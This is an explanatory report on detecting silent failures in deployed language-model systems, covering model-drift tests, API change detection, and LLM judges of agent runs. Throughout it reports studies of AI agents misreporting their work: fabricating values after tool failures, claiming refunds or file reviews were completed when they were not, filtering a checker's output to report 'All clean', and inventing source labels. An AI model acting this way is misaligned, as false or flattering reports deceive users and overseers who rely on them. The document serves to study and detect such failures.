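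In the airline example, a fall to 80% would trigger the alarm after about 75 checks on average. The alarm would take much longer if the assistant had been healthy for a long time first, because the stake keeps shrinking while the assistant is healthy. After 1,000 healthy checks, the stake would typically need more than 800 checks at the lower pass rate just to get back to 1. Restarting the bet from time to time avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a problem of controlling false alarms while keeping the delay before detection short.

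In Li's comparison, an e-process raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams and still detected the real changes more often than the ordinary test. Continuous monitoring needs more data, however. Kotawala calculated that resolving the MMLU-Pro comparisons this way would take about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test, and this higher requirement left a fifth pair of neighbouring models unresolved.

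A statistically sound alarm may still not mean that the system being tested has changed. If an LLM judge produces the scores, they can fall because the judge's provider updated it. To detect this, Li sets aside 200 answers with human ratings and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five new answers. These answers never change, so a shift in their scores has to come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another Gemini model that scored slightly more generously, this check identified the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. In the remaining 10, it reported no change.

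### Watching a model from outside

An airline that buys access to a model through an API has a harder time noticing changes than the company that runs the model, because the provider may change the weights, the chips or the system prompt without telling anyone. Running an 1,880-question evaluation every hour would be far too expensive and would usually find no change. It is much cheaper to test only whether the model's output has changed at all.

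Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a single letter. Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest next tokens, along with the text. Almost any change to a model's weights alters these numbers slightly, whatever the prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
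2. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed. The benchmark tests used ten requests for each period.
3. Average each token's log probability over the requests. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value in that list.
4. Do the same at a later time, and calculate the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
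5. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

For $n$ tokens with averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, the difference in step 4 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose there are only two tokens. One token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.56 and the other's from −1.20 to −1.10, so $S$ is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has very probably changed. This procedure, called a permutation test, needs no assumption about the shape of the noise because the shuffles show how large a difference chance can produce.

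To measure how accurately their method detects changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models by training them a little further, removing some weights or adding noise. They compared their method with two others. One tracks a model's score on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

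| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The top two methods differ in accuracy by less than the margin of error, but one costs far more than the other. Log-probability tracking could often detect even a single step of additional training. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less.

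The test cost 14 cents a year, so Chauvin and colleagues could watch a large part of the market. They checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Using a very strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so users might expect the same model every time. They detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

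Nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it also means the true number of changes may be higher.

The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. A provider could also recognise the "x" requests and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model, although the provider would look very bad if anyone found out.

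### Near-ties and fingerprints

Most customers see only a model's text, which carries much less information than its token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that works around this limit by using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. The paper calls these prompts border inputs.

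When two tokens are nearly tied, lowering the temperature makes a small change to the model easier to detect. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a change to the model raises one score by 0.03. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.7%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 95%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token is clearly ahead.

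Rounding and small fluctuations in real systems make exact ties common enough to find, though in theory they ought to be almost impossible. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each near-tie 50 times for reference. For each later check, they send five of these prompts three times each, or 15 requests in total. If the model has changed, usually only one of the tied tokens still appears.

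On altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. The closest text-only alternative reached 0.88 for $67. The search for near-ties succeeded on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many requests the researchers allowed.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. This match is better evidence than the unconfirmed changes from log-probability tracking, but it is only one case.

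Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Together these vectors make up the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, it calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

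$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are replies from the first fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are replies from the second. If the model hasn't changed, replies from different fingerprints are about as far apart as replies from the same fingerprint, so the result is close to zero. The system adds up these distances, runs a permutation test and combines the p-values over time using e-values. After it reports a change, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

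Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. Four of them showed up in the first fingerprint taken after the change: a switch to another model family, a new version, different serving software and a less precise number format. The fifth, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect, so a customer who took one every few hours would have waited days.

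| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must return | Log probabilities | Text | Text |
| Prompts | "x" for every model | Near-ties found for each endpoint | One fixed set for every model |
| Requests per check | 10 in the benchmark | 15 | 800 |
| After a change | Same prompt still works | May need new near-ties | Same prompts still work |

B3IT costs much less per check, but once a change breaks a tie, the prompt that revealed it can't be used again. Stability Monitor uses a fixed set of prompts, so it can compare different providers of the same model. In November 2025, it reported a change at almost every check of Kimi-K2 on the provider DeepInfra, and none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, Kimi-K2's developer. DeepInfra probably didn't replace the model every few hours, but constantly varying hardware and software could produce the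 same result. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a change from permanent instability.

### Has someone swapped the model?

All three methods react to any systematic change in the output, including harmless ones. A customer who uses them to check whether a reseller is supplying the model they paid for could therefore accuse an honest reseller of fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) explains that a new system prompt or a different sampling setting can shift the replies considerably even when the model is the same.

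Auditors therefore look for features that persist despite such adjustments. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of changes between minimum and high reasoning effort on the same model, so a flag doesn't always mean the model was replaced.

*KBF* (2026) uses the boundary of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints, but so few endpoints are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

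A dishonest reseller might replace the model for only some requests, which would be as hard to detect as the fault in one request out of 125. If 0.8% of requests went to another model, a customer who sent one test request an hour would have an 18% chance of reaching that model in a day, and one odd reply among 24 would hardly change an average. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the replies together, while a partial substitution adds a few outliers and leaves most replies unchanged. The same idea might help to detect a routing fault if the fault produces unusual text, not just worse answers.

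### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Public concern about unannounced changes dates to at least 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and a smaller share of its code ran without editing. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

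Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged its best model. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, objected that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. It examined an early version of the study, in which every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The critique added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version nearly everything composite. On this evidence, neither version could test for primes, and the update had only changed which way they guessed. The June version scored lower on working code because it put extra text around its code, which the test counted as a failure.

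The revised study includes 500 composite numbers and still reports the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. It may disagree with the critique because the two used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or had another small factor, while the critique's set excluded every number with a factor below 30. A model that answers "prime" unless the number has an obvious factor would do well on the random set and badly on the harder one.

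Another result in the study also suggests that behaviour changed more than ability. The test prompt told the model to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it did not follow the instruction and usually answered only yes or no, so the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the accuracy gap between the two versions was only 8.6 points.

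The distinction was little help to someone who had built a product on the March version. Their prompt had stopped working, as acknowledged in the critique itself. An evaluation measures a model together with a prompt, so a drop in the score isn't enough to tell whether a different prompt would restore it.

Change detectors reveal even less about quality. A different token after the letter "x" shows that something has changed, but it could be a fault, a repair or new chips. When the provider Parasail confirmed a change that Stability Monitor had reported, the cause was a move to other hardware after a machine failed. The fingerprint didn't show whether the answers had become better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

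That investigation needs as many graded answers from both versions as the sample-size formula requires, and by then the old version may be gone. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI kept dated copies of both available for a few months. When a provider changes a model under the same name, customers can make the comparison only if they saved and graded enough of the old model's answers before the change.

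## Why do logs and dashboards show nothing wrong?

A company's monitoring software runs continuously, though the company may grade its assistant's answers only occasionally. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide by Google's reliability engineers, recommends four measurements above all others. The table shows what happens to each when the airline's agent confirms a refund it never issued.

| Measurement | What it records | Effect of the false confirmation |
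|---|---|---|
| Latency | How long each request takes | None, or slightly faster |
| Traffic | How many requests arrive | None |
| Errors | What share of requests fail | None, because the server returns status 200 |
| Saturation | How close the system is to capacity | None |

The dashboard might even improve a little, since the agent replies sooner when it skips the refund call.

Google's guide counts a successful status code with the wrong content as an error, but says only end-to-end tests can detect this. The airline could run a test every ten minutes that cancels a booking through the agent and checks that the refund reaches the database. If the agent falsely confirms one refund in 200, a day's 144 tests have a 51% chance of catching at least one. The engineers might then see one failure and 143 successes, and the guide says never to alert anyone just because "something seems a bit weird".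 This advice is sensible because people who get many vague alerts start to ignore all of them, but something that seems a bit weird may be the only early sign of a silent failure.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. In 14.5% of the high-severity AI incidents, the service returned a result without an error, but the content was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned.

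Some of this gap is probably because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and the AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. More sensitive monitors would also raise more false alarms, and 11.0% of the monitors' alarms on AI services were already false, compared with 3.8% on other services.

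### One assistant and its 22 silent failures

The personal assistant that Wu built and studied shows in much more detail how such failures happen. It runs on a single Mac, connects models from eight providers to WhatsApp and Discord, and has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which send the user digests. It has 4,286 unit tests, plus 827 governance checks that automatically test whether the code and settings follow the project's rules. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator showed it was healthy.

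Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated programs.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A command behaved differently on the Mac than on the Linux development machine |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and used a fallback for five days |
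| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert arrived without the cause of the failure |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a false news analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

Only the fabrications among these failures need a system that produces language. Engineers who have never used a language model would recognise most of the others, so a team that adds an AI model to its product still has to deal with all the old ways software can fail silently.

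### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

One of the fabrications concerned Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Every night, the assistant looks for connections among about 290 saved notes. A language model first extracts the noteworthy points, which Wu calls signals, and another call combines them into an analysis for the user. One night the following happened:

1. Some text from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.
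2. The code that packaged the notes for the model failed at that character and produced an incomplete request.
3. The program that forwards requests to the models rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed the message to standard output, the channel through which a program returns its results.
5. The script that had called the program saved everything on that channel as signals.
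6. The second model call received error messages in place of signals and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
7. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu thinks the model chose this subject because trouble at a platform was the likeliest story to fit a list of error codes.

The most important of Wu's several repairs was a three-character change that sends the log message to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics. If Wu had only removed the malformed character, that night's digest would have been fine, but the next error of any kind could have reached the model the same way.

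The other three fabrications also began with text in the wrong place. In one, the assistant had saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for giving a background program access to the whole disk. In another, a digest announced a public release under a version number that existed only in the project's internal notes. In the last, a fallback script sent leftover headings as a weekly review without using a language model, but recorded that a model had written it.

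### Fail-plausible behaviour in controlled tests

Four incidents on one computer can't show whether models in general turn errors into plausible answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. When the prompt resembled those in commercial products, 14.10% of the replies either stated a value the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for withholding the value.

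The rate of dishonest replies depended mostly on the status the tool returned. When the status was "error", the model never gave a dishonest reply. When it was "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of the replies were dishonest. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes replies that present an unusable value as the answer, and a customer would notice a balance of "[REDACTED]".

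Agents that work with real files and databases behave similarly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied them access. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5% of its runs, but it did so in 27.2% of the runs where the data was incomplete.

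The agents seldom questioned incomplete or garbled data. In 91% of the runs with these faults, they repeated the affected call at most once. In both experiments, models were far more likely to invent an answer when a fault looked like data. Wu's logging function had made an error look like data.

### How an error loses its cause

The assistant's evening digest failed two days in a row with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. The digest failed because the daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The assistant had been relying on that provider since it stopped using its main one after repeated failures.

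The backup provider's response contained this explanation, but the response passed through three programs before Wu saw the alert. The first wrapped it in a general 502 error, the second read only the error's short description, and the third reduced that to a number and a phrase. Each step was reasonable, but together they removed everything that could have helped Wu fix the problem.

Wu counts this as a silent failure because no usable information reached a person. Another researcher might not, since an alert did arrive, and Wu accepts that two or three of the 22 incidents are borderline in this way. Dilution also matters more in an AI system. If the last program in the chain had passed the bare error message to a language model, the model could have invented another story from it.

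### Checks that ran nothing

Wu's governance checks failed without showing an error, just like the system they were supposed to guard. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field in a settings file, but 67 of the checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those, the program ran empty code, which produces no errors, so all 67 checks passed for months.

A related bug affected the daily summary, which counted checks that had failed but ignored those that had crashed. It could therefore report that every rule held when many checks had not finished. A dashboard showing 827 passing checks is reassuring only if someone has seen that each check can fail.

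### Who noticed, and how long it took

A person reading the assistant's output as a user discovered roughly 70% of the failures. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

The silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour case began when an agent wrote notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software that runs the assistant treats text in this file as an instruction to answer every message with a short acknowledgement, which it deletes instead of sending. The user got no replies, although every component worked as designed.

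The 60-day case was a backup that macOS had blocked for security reasons. The same security rules blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, so the tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the blank results as normal. Most of the failures that went unnoticed for a long time began in similar gaps, between a program and its operating system or between a finished job and its schedule. Bugs within a single program were usually found much sooner.

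Wu also asked whether the governance checks that existed before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. The checks would have prevented none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the fault involved something no check had ever covered. Wu judged that the guards added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the 15.

The zero was almost guaranteed, because an incident entered the study only if the automatic indicators had missed it. Failures that the checks caught in time never became incidents, and nobody knows how many there were. The 13 is a judgement by the people who wrote the guards. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, classified every incident without an independent coder, and Claude also helped write the postmortems and drafted the paper.

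The 70% comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the figure may be lower elsewhere. The true maximum could be longer than 60 days, because the study couldn't include failures that were still silent when it ended. The study is much better evidence of how silent failures happen than of how common they are. The code and postmortems are public, so anyone can trace what led to the Hugging Face story step by step.

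### What a trace of an agent contains

Because ordinary logs leave out the text that misled the model, many teams now record traces. Most of the work on a common format for traces happens in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a trace as a tree of "spans" that each record one timed operation. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and each model call and tool use has its own span below it.

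By default, a span holds only facts about the operation, such as the model's name, the token count, the duration and the reason the model stopped. The airline's false refund would be visible as a missing span for the refund tool, but a wrong refund amount wouldn't be, because OpenTelemetry leaves out a tool's arguments unless a developer turns on content capture.

In the Hugging Face case, a default trace would have shown some failed calls followed by a normal one. With content capture on, Wu could have opened the final prompt and seen a list of error messages instead of the signals.

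OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. In October, *OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described them as in development.

Companies are adopting them anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry trace export in October. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the code that records traces from new frameworks. A separate program then compares the recorded data with the conventions, and engineers review the result.

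An unfinished standard can also cause silent failures. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), one version renamed the attribute `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Fngi warns that after a change like this, a dashboard that filters by the old name can lose part of its data without showing an error. The graph would drop, as if traffic had fallen. Fngi recommends translating all names into one agreed form before storing the data, and regularly checking that the dashboard covers as much traffic as it should. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, gives similar advice about token counts, which don't mean the same thing everywhere.

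### What recording everything costs

OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out by default because they can contain sensitive data. If an airline recorded them, its traces could include names, passport numbers and medical reasons for cancelling a trip. This would create a second copy of the information in a system that engineers open routinely. But without the prompts, engineers lack the evidence they need to investigate a complaint, a problem Anthropic's engineers had in 2025.

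Full traces are also large, because the input of every call includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose each of 50 calls adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation itself is 100,000 tokens long, but a trace that stores the complete input of every call contains

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 2{,}550{,}000$$

tokens, or about 10 megabytes of text. Ten thousand such conversations a day would take up roughly 100 gigabytes.

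If a company keeps only 1% of its traces, the one it needs to investigate a complaint will be missing 99 times out of 100. Deleting all traces after a week reduces volume and privacy risk, but some of Wu's failures stayed hidden for much longer. A reasonable compromise is to keep the default metadata for months and the full text for a few days, with a longer period for conversations customers have reported.

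### What a complete trace still can't show

Even a full trace contains only what passed through the system. If the refund tool returns "ok" and the bank later rejects the payment, the trace will look the same as one from a successful refund. An engineer would have to compare the trace with the bank's records to find the fault.

It is also hard to notice from traces that something never happened, because a job that nobody scheduled leaves no trace. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study of the same assistant, describes a nightly analysis whose footer gave a count of 19 sources, although four of them had never reached the model. The recorded prompt would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know which sources it should have contained.

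A trace also doesn't show why a model produced a particular output. It may include the model's written reasoning, but that is generated text too. Sethi and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

### Keeping errors out of the model's input

Wu's main defence against fabrication is to stop stray text from reaching the model. A program now searches the whole code base for diagnostic messages sent to the wrong channel. The assistant also tags every system alert and removes it from the chat history before the model reads it. Neither measure needs a language model to judge anything, so both take little compute and are fairly easy to test.

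The model needs some of the risky text, so Wu keeps it and labels where it came from. Each source gets one of five credibility levels, and the model must tag any claim that connects different subjects as strong evidence or weak association. After Wu introduced these labels and stricter instructions not to make things up, certain typical patterns of unsupported argument became 53% to 92% less common in the affected job. The comparison only covers wording before and after the changes, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining claims were true.

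A model can also invent the labels. In August 2026, Wu noticed that a nightly analysis had given one source a credibility level that didn't exist and had raised a social media post to a higher level. That same day, Wu wrote a program that compares every label with the permitted list and the known source.

Sethi and colleagues added a prompt instruction requiring the model to begin its reply with a line stating whether the tool's retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and an ordinary program can read the line and alert someone. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result worked less well, perhaps because they didn't give it an approved alternative to answering. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model would report a failure when the tool had worked.

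### Breaking the system on purpose

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by accident while testing a new one. Wu deliberately broke the rule the new check was meant to enforce, and the check still passed. Wu calls this method sabotage validation and now requires it for every new check. The airline could do the same on a test copy of its system. It would make the agent confirm a refund without calling the refund tool, then see whether an alert arrives.

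Sabotage also revealed that some checks searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own text. In a larger exercise, Wu tried 16 ways of damaging the assistant, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The guards caught all 16 only after Wu added new guards.

In the follow-up study, Wu examined what each of the assistant's remaining safeguards would report if the thing it checked had already failed. Several would have reported success. The program that verified the audit log returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the entire log. A scan for leaked passwords printed the same "no leaks" message whether it found nothing or could not run. One alert searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its unit test had always passed because the test supplied the phrase.

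Breaking a system on purpose can prove that a check detects the fault its author had in mind, but it gives little evidence that the check will detect others. Wu built an automatic reader that scans the assistant's output with five rules based on past incidents. The rules caught all six known examples of fabrication and raised no false alarms on four sound ones. When Wu switched off the rule that each known example depended on, the reader missed that example, which confirmed that the rule was needed to catch it. The rules caught none of four new kinds of fabrication. The reader then ran for 12 days with alerts enabled and raised none, which could mean either that nothing was wrong or that it had missed something.

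### Reading the output every week

Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed. Wu looks for unnecessary alerts and late messages, and assesses how much useful information the messages contain and how good the replies are. During the study, Wu kept finding more in these sessions than the automatic checks did.

It works partly because Wu knows what yesterday's digest looked like and what today's should contain. A reviewer at an airline would have neither advantage. If the airline handles 50,000 conversations a week, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. The reviewer would also have to check the refunds table to recognise a false refund confirmation.

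A program that reads output can do only part of this work. By the time of the follow-up, Wu had labelled 24 incidents, and 16 left no faulty text for such a program to find. People still noticed most of the original 22, because a person can also realise that a message is missing or that many messages have something odd in common.

In August 2026, for example, Wu saw that nearly all the citations in the nightly analysis came from a single month, because the program was taking its material from one end of the archive. The first repair passed all 22 of its new tests but only moved the selection to the other end, and Wu found the next analyses just as lopsided. None of the tests checked the dates a reader would see. After a second repair, Wu added an automatic alert for when the citations cover fewer than three months or more than 80% of the dates fall in one month.

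## Can another model tell a failed run from a successful one?

A reviewer who reads 100 of an airline's 50,000 weekly conversations leaves nearly all of them unread, and a program can check only what an engineer can state as an exact rule. Many teams therefore have an LLM judge grade the outputs or traces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually come to use one. They collect hundreds or thousands of outputs, find they can't grade them all by hand, and write code for the easy checks, such as a word limit. The remaining qualities, such as conciseness, are very hard to program, but an LLM judge can grade them from a one-sentence description.

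False success is a hard test for this practice, because the judge's input usually includes the same confident message that convinced the customer.

### Five judges and 616 false confirmations

Advani tested judges on recorded runs from two benchmarks. In one, tau2-bench, agents from eight model families deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a program compares the final database with the state it should be in. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed this comparison. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for set phrases. For example, "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and "I'm unable to" as an honest failure.

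In AppWorld, older models such as GPT-4o operate email, shopping and payment apps. Some of these agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their prose.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that the agent reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

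These figures are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. About one in ten of all airline runs ended in a false success. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but the evidence for this is only one domain with 15 cases. The AppWorld figure excludes agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished.

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures on tau2-bench to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model generates long reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to produce arguments that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

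Advani then asked five judges, with five different prompts, whether the agent had completed the task. The measure of their accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score $s$ than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

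A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. GPT-4o never scored above 0.55. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's description of the agent's task didn't improve its score, which was 0.63.

The judges' scores followed the wording of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the database showed. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC by only 0.06.

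Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and word pairs, give rarer ones more weight, and learn which ones go with false success. On tasks that weren't in the training data, one reached 0.83. For AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95. For instance, an agent that lists past payments several times and then reports success probably hasn't made a payment.

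### How much of the gap is real

The AppWorld result is weaker evidence about judges than it seems, because the test compared false successes with honest failures, and both kinds of run had failed. The best judge scored only 0.54, but a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it can tell the two kinds of failure apart, but the test didn't measure whether it can pick out false successes from real ones.

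The tau2-bench comparison is fairer, although the phrases used to identify false successes may have helped the classifiers. A run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a completion phrase and no apology or handover, while a true success could have any closing message. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative terms and, separately, hiding the closing message. Neither changed the classifier's accuracy much. A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

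The database labels may be less reliable. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. If some of these remain in tau2-bench, a judge that correctly passes a run may be marked wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes re-running the benchmark's grader before calling an agent's claim false, which separates false reports from some grading errors.

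The classifiers also perform worse outside the domain they were trained on. When one is trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score drops to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score recovers to between 0.79 and 0.83. A judge can start without any examples, and the judges in this study are now old models.

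### Judges that compare claims with records

Newer agents still make false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 recent models to review collections of 100 files or more. A program counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool records. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

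Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The tasks were designed to demand thoroughness, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but the method is useful more widely. A program checked which files the agent had opened, and an LLM judge only had to decide whether the report admitted that some were left unopened.

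Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built a similar judge for real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of conversations they studied, one agent filtered a checking tool's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, 236, and reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the check had run.

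Yang and colleagues' detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, picks out each checkable claim in a report, compares it with the earlier records and quotes the evidence. They compared the detector with the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One-line request | 60% | 79% |
| Claim-by-claim detector | 87% | 91% |

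For example, the detector detected a mismatch that the simple request missed: a list described as having "infinite scroll" actually had a "Load more" button. The comparison left out claims that the human annotators couldn't settle from the records, and those are likely to be hard for a judge too.

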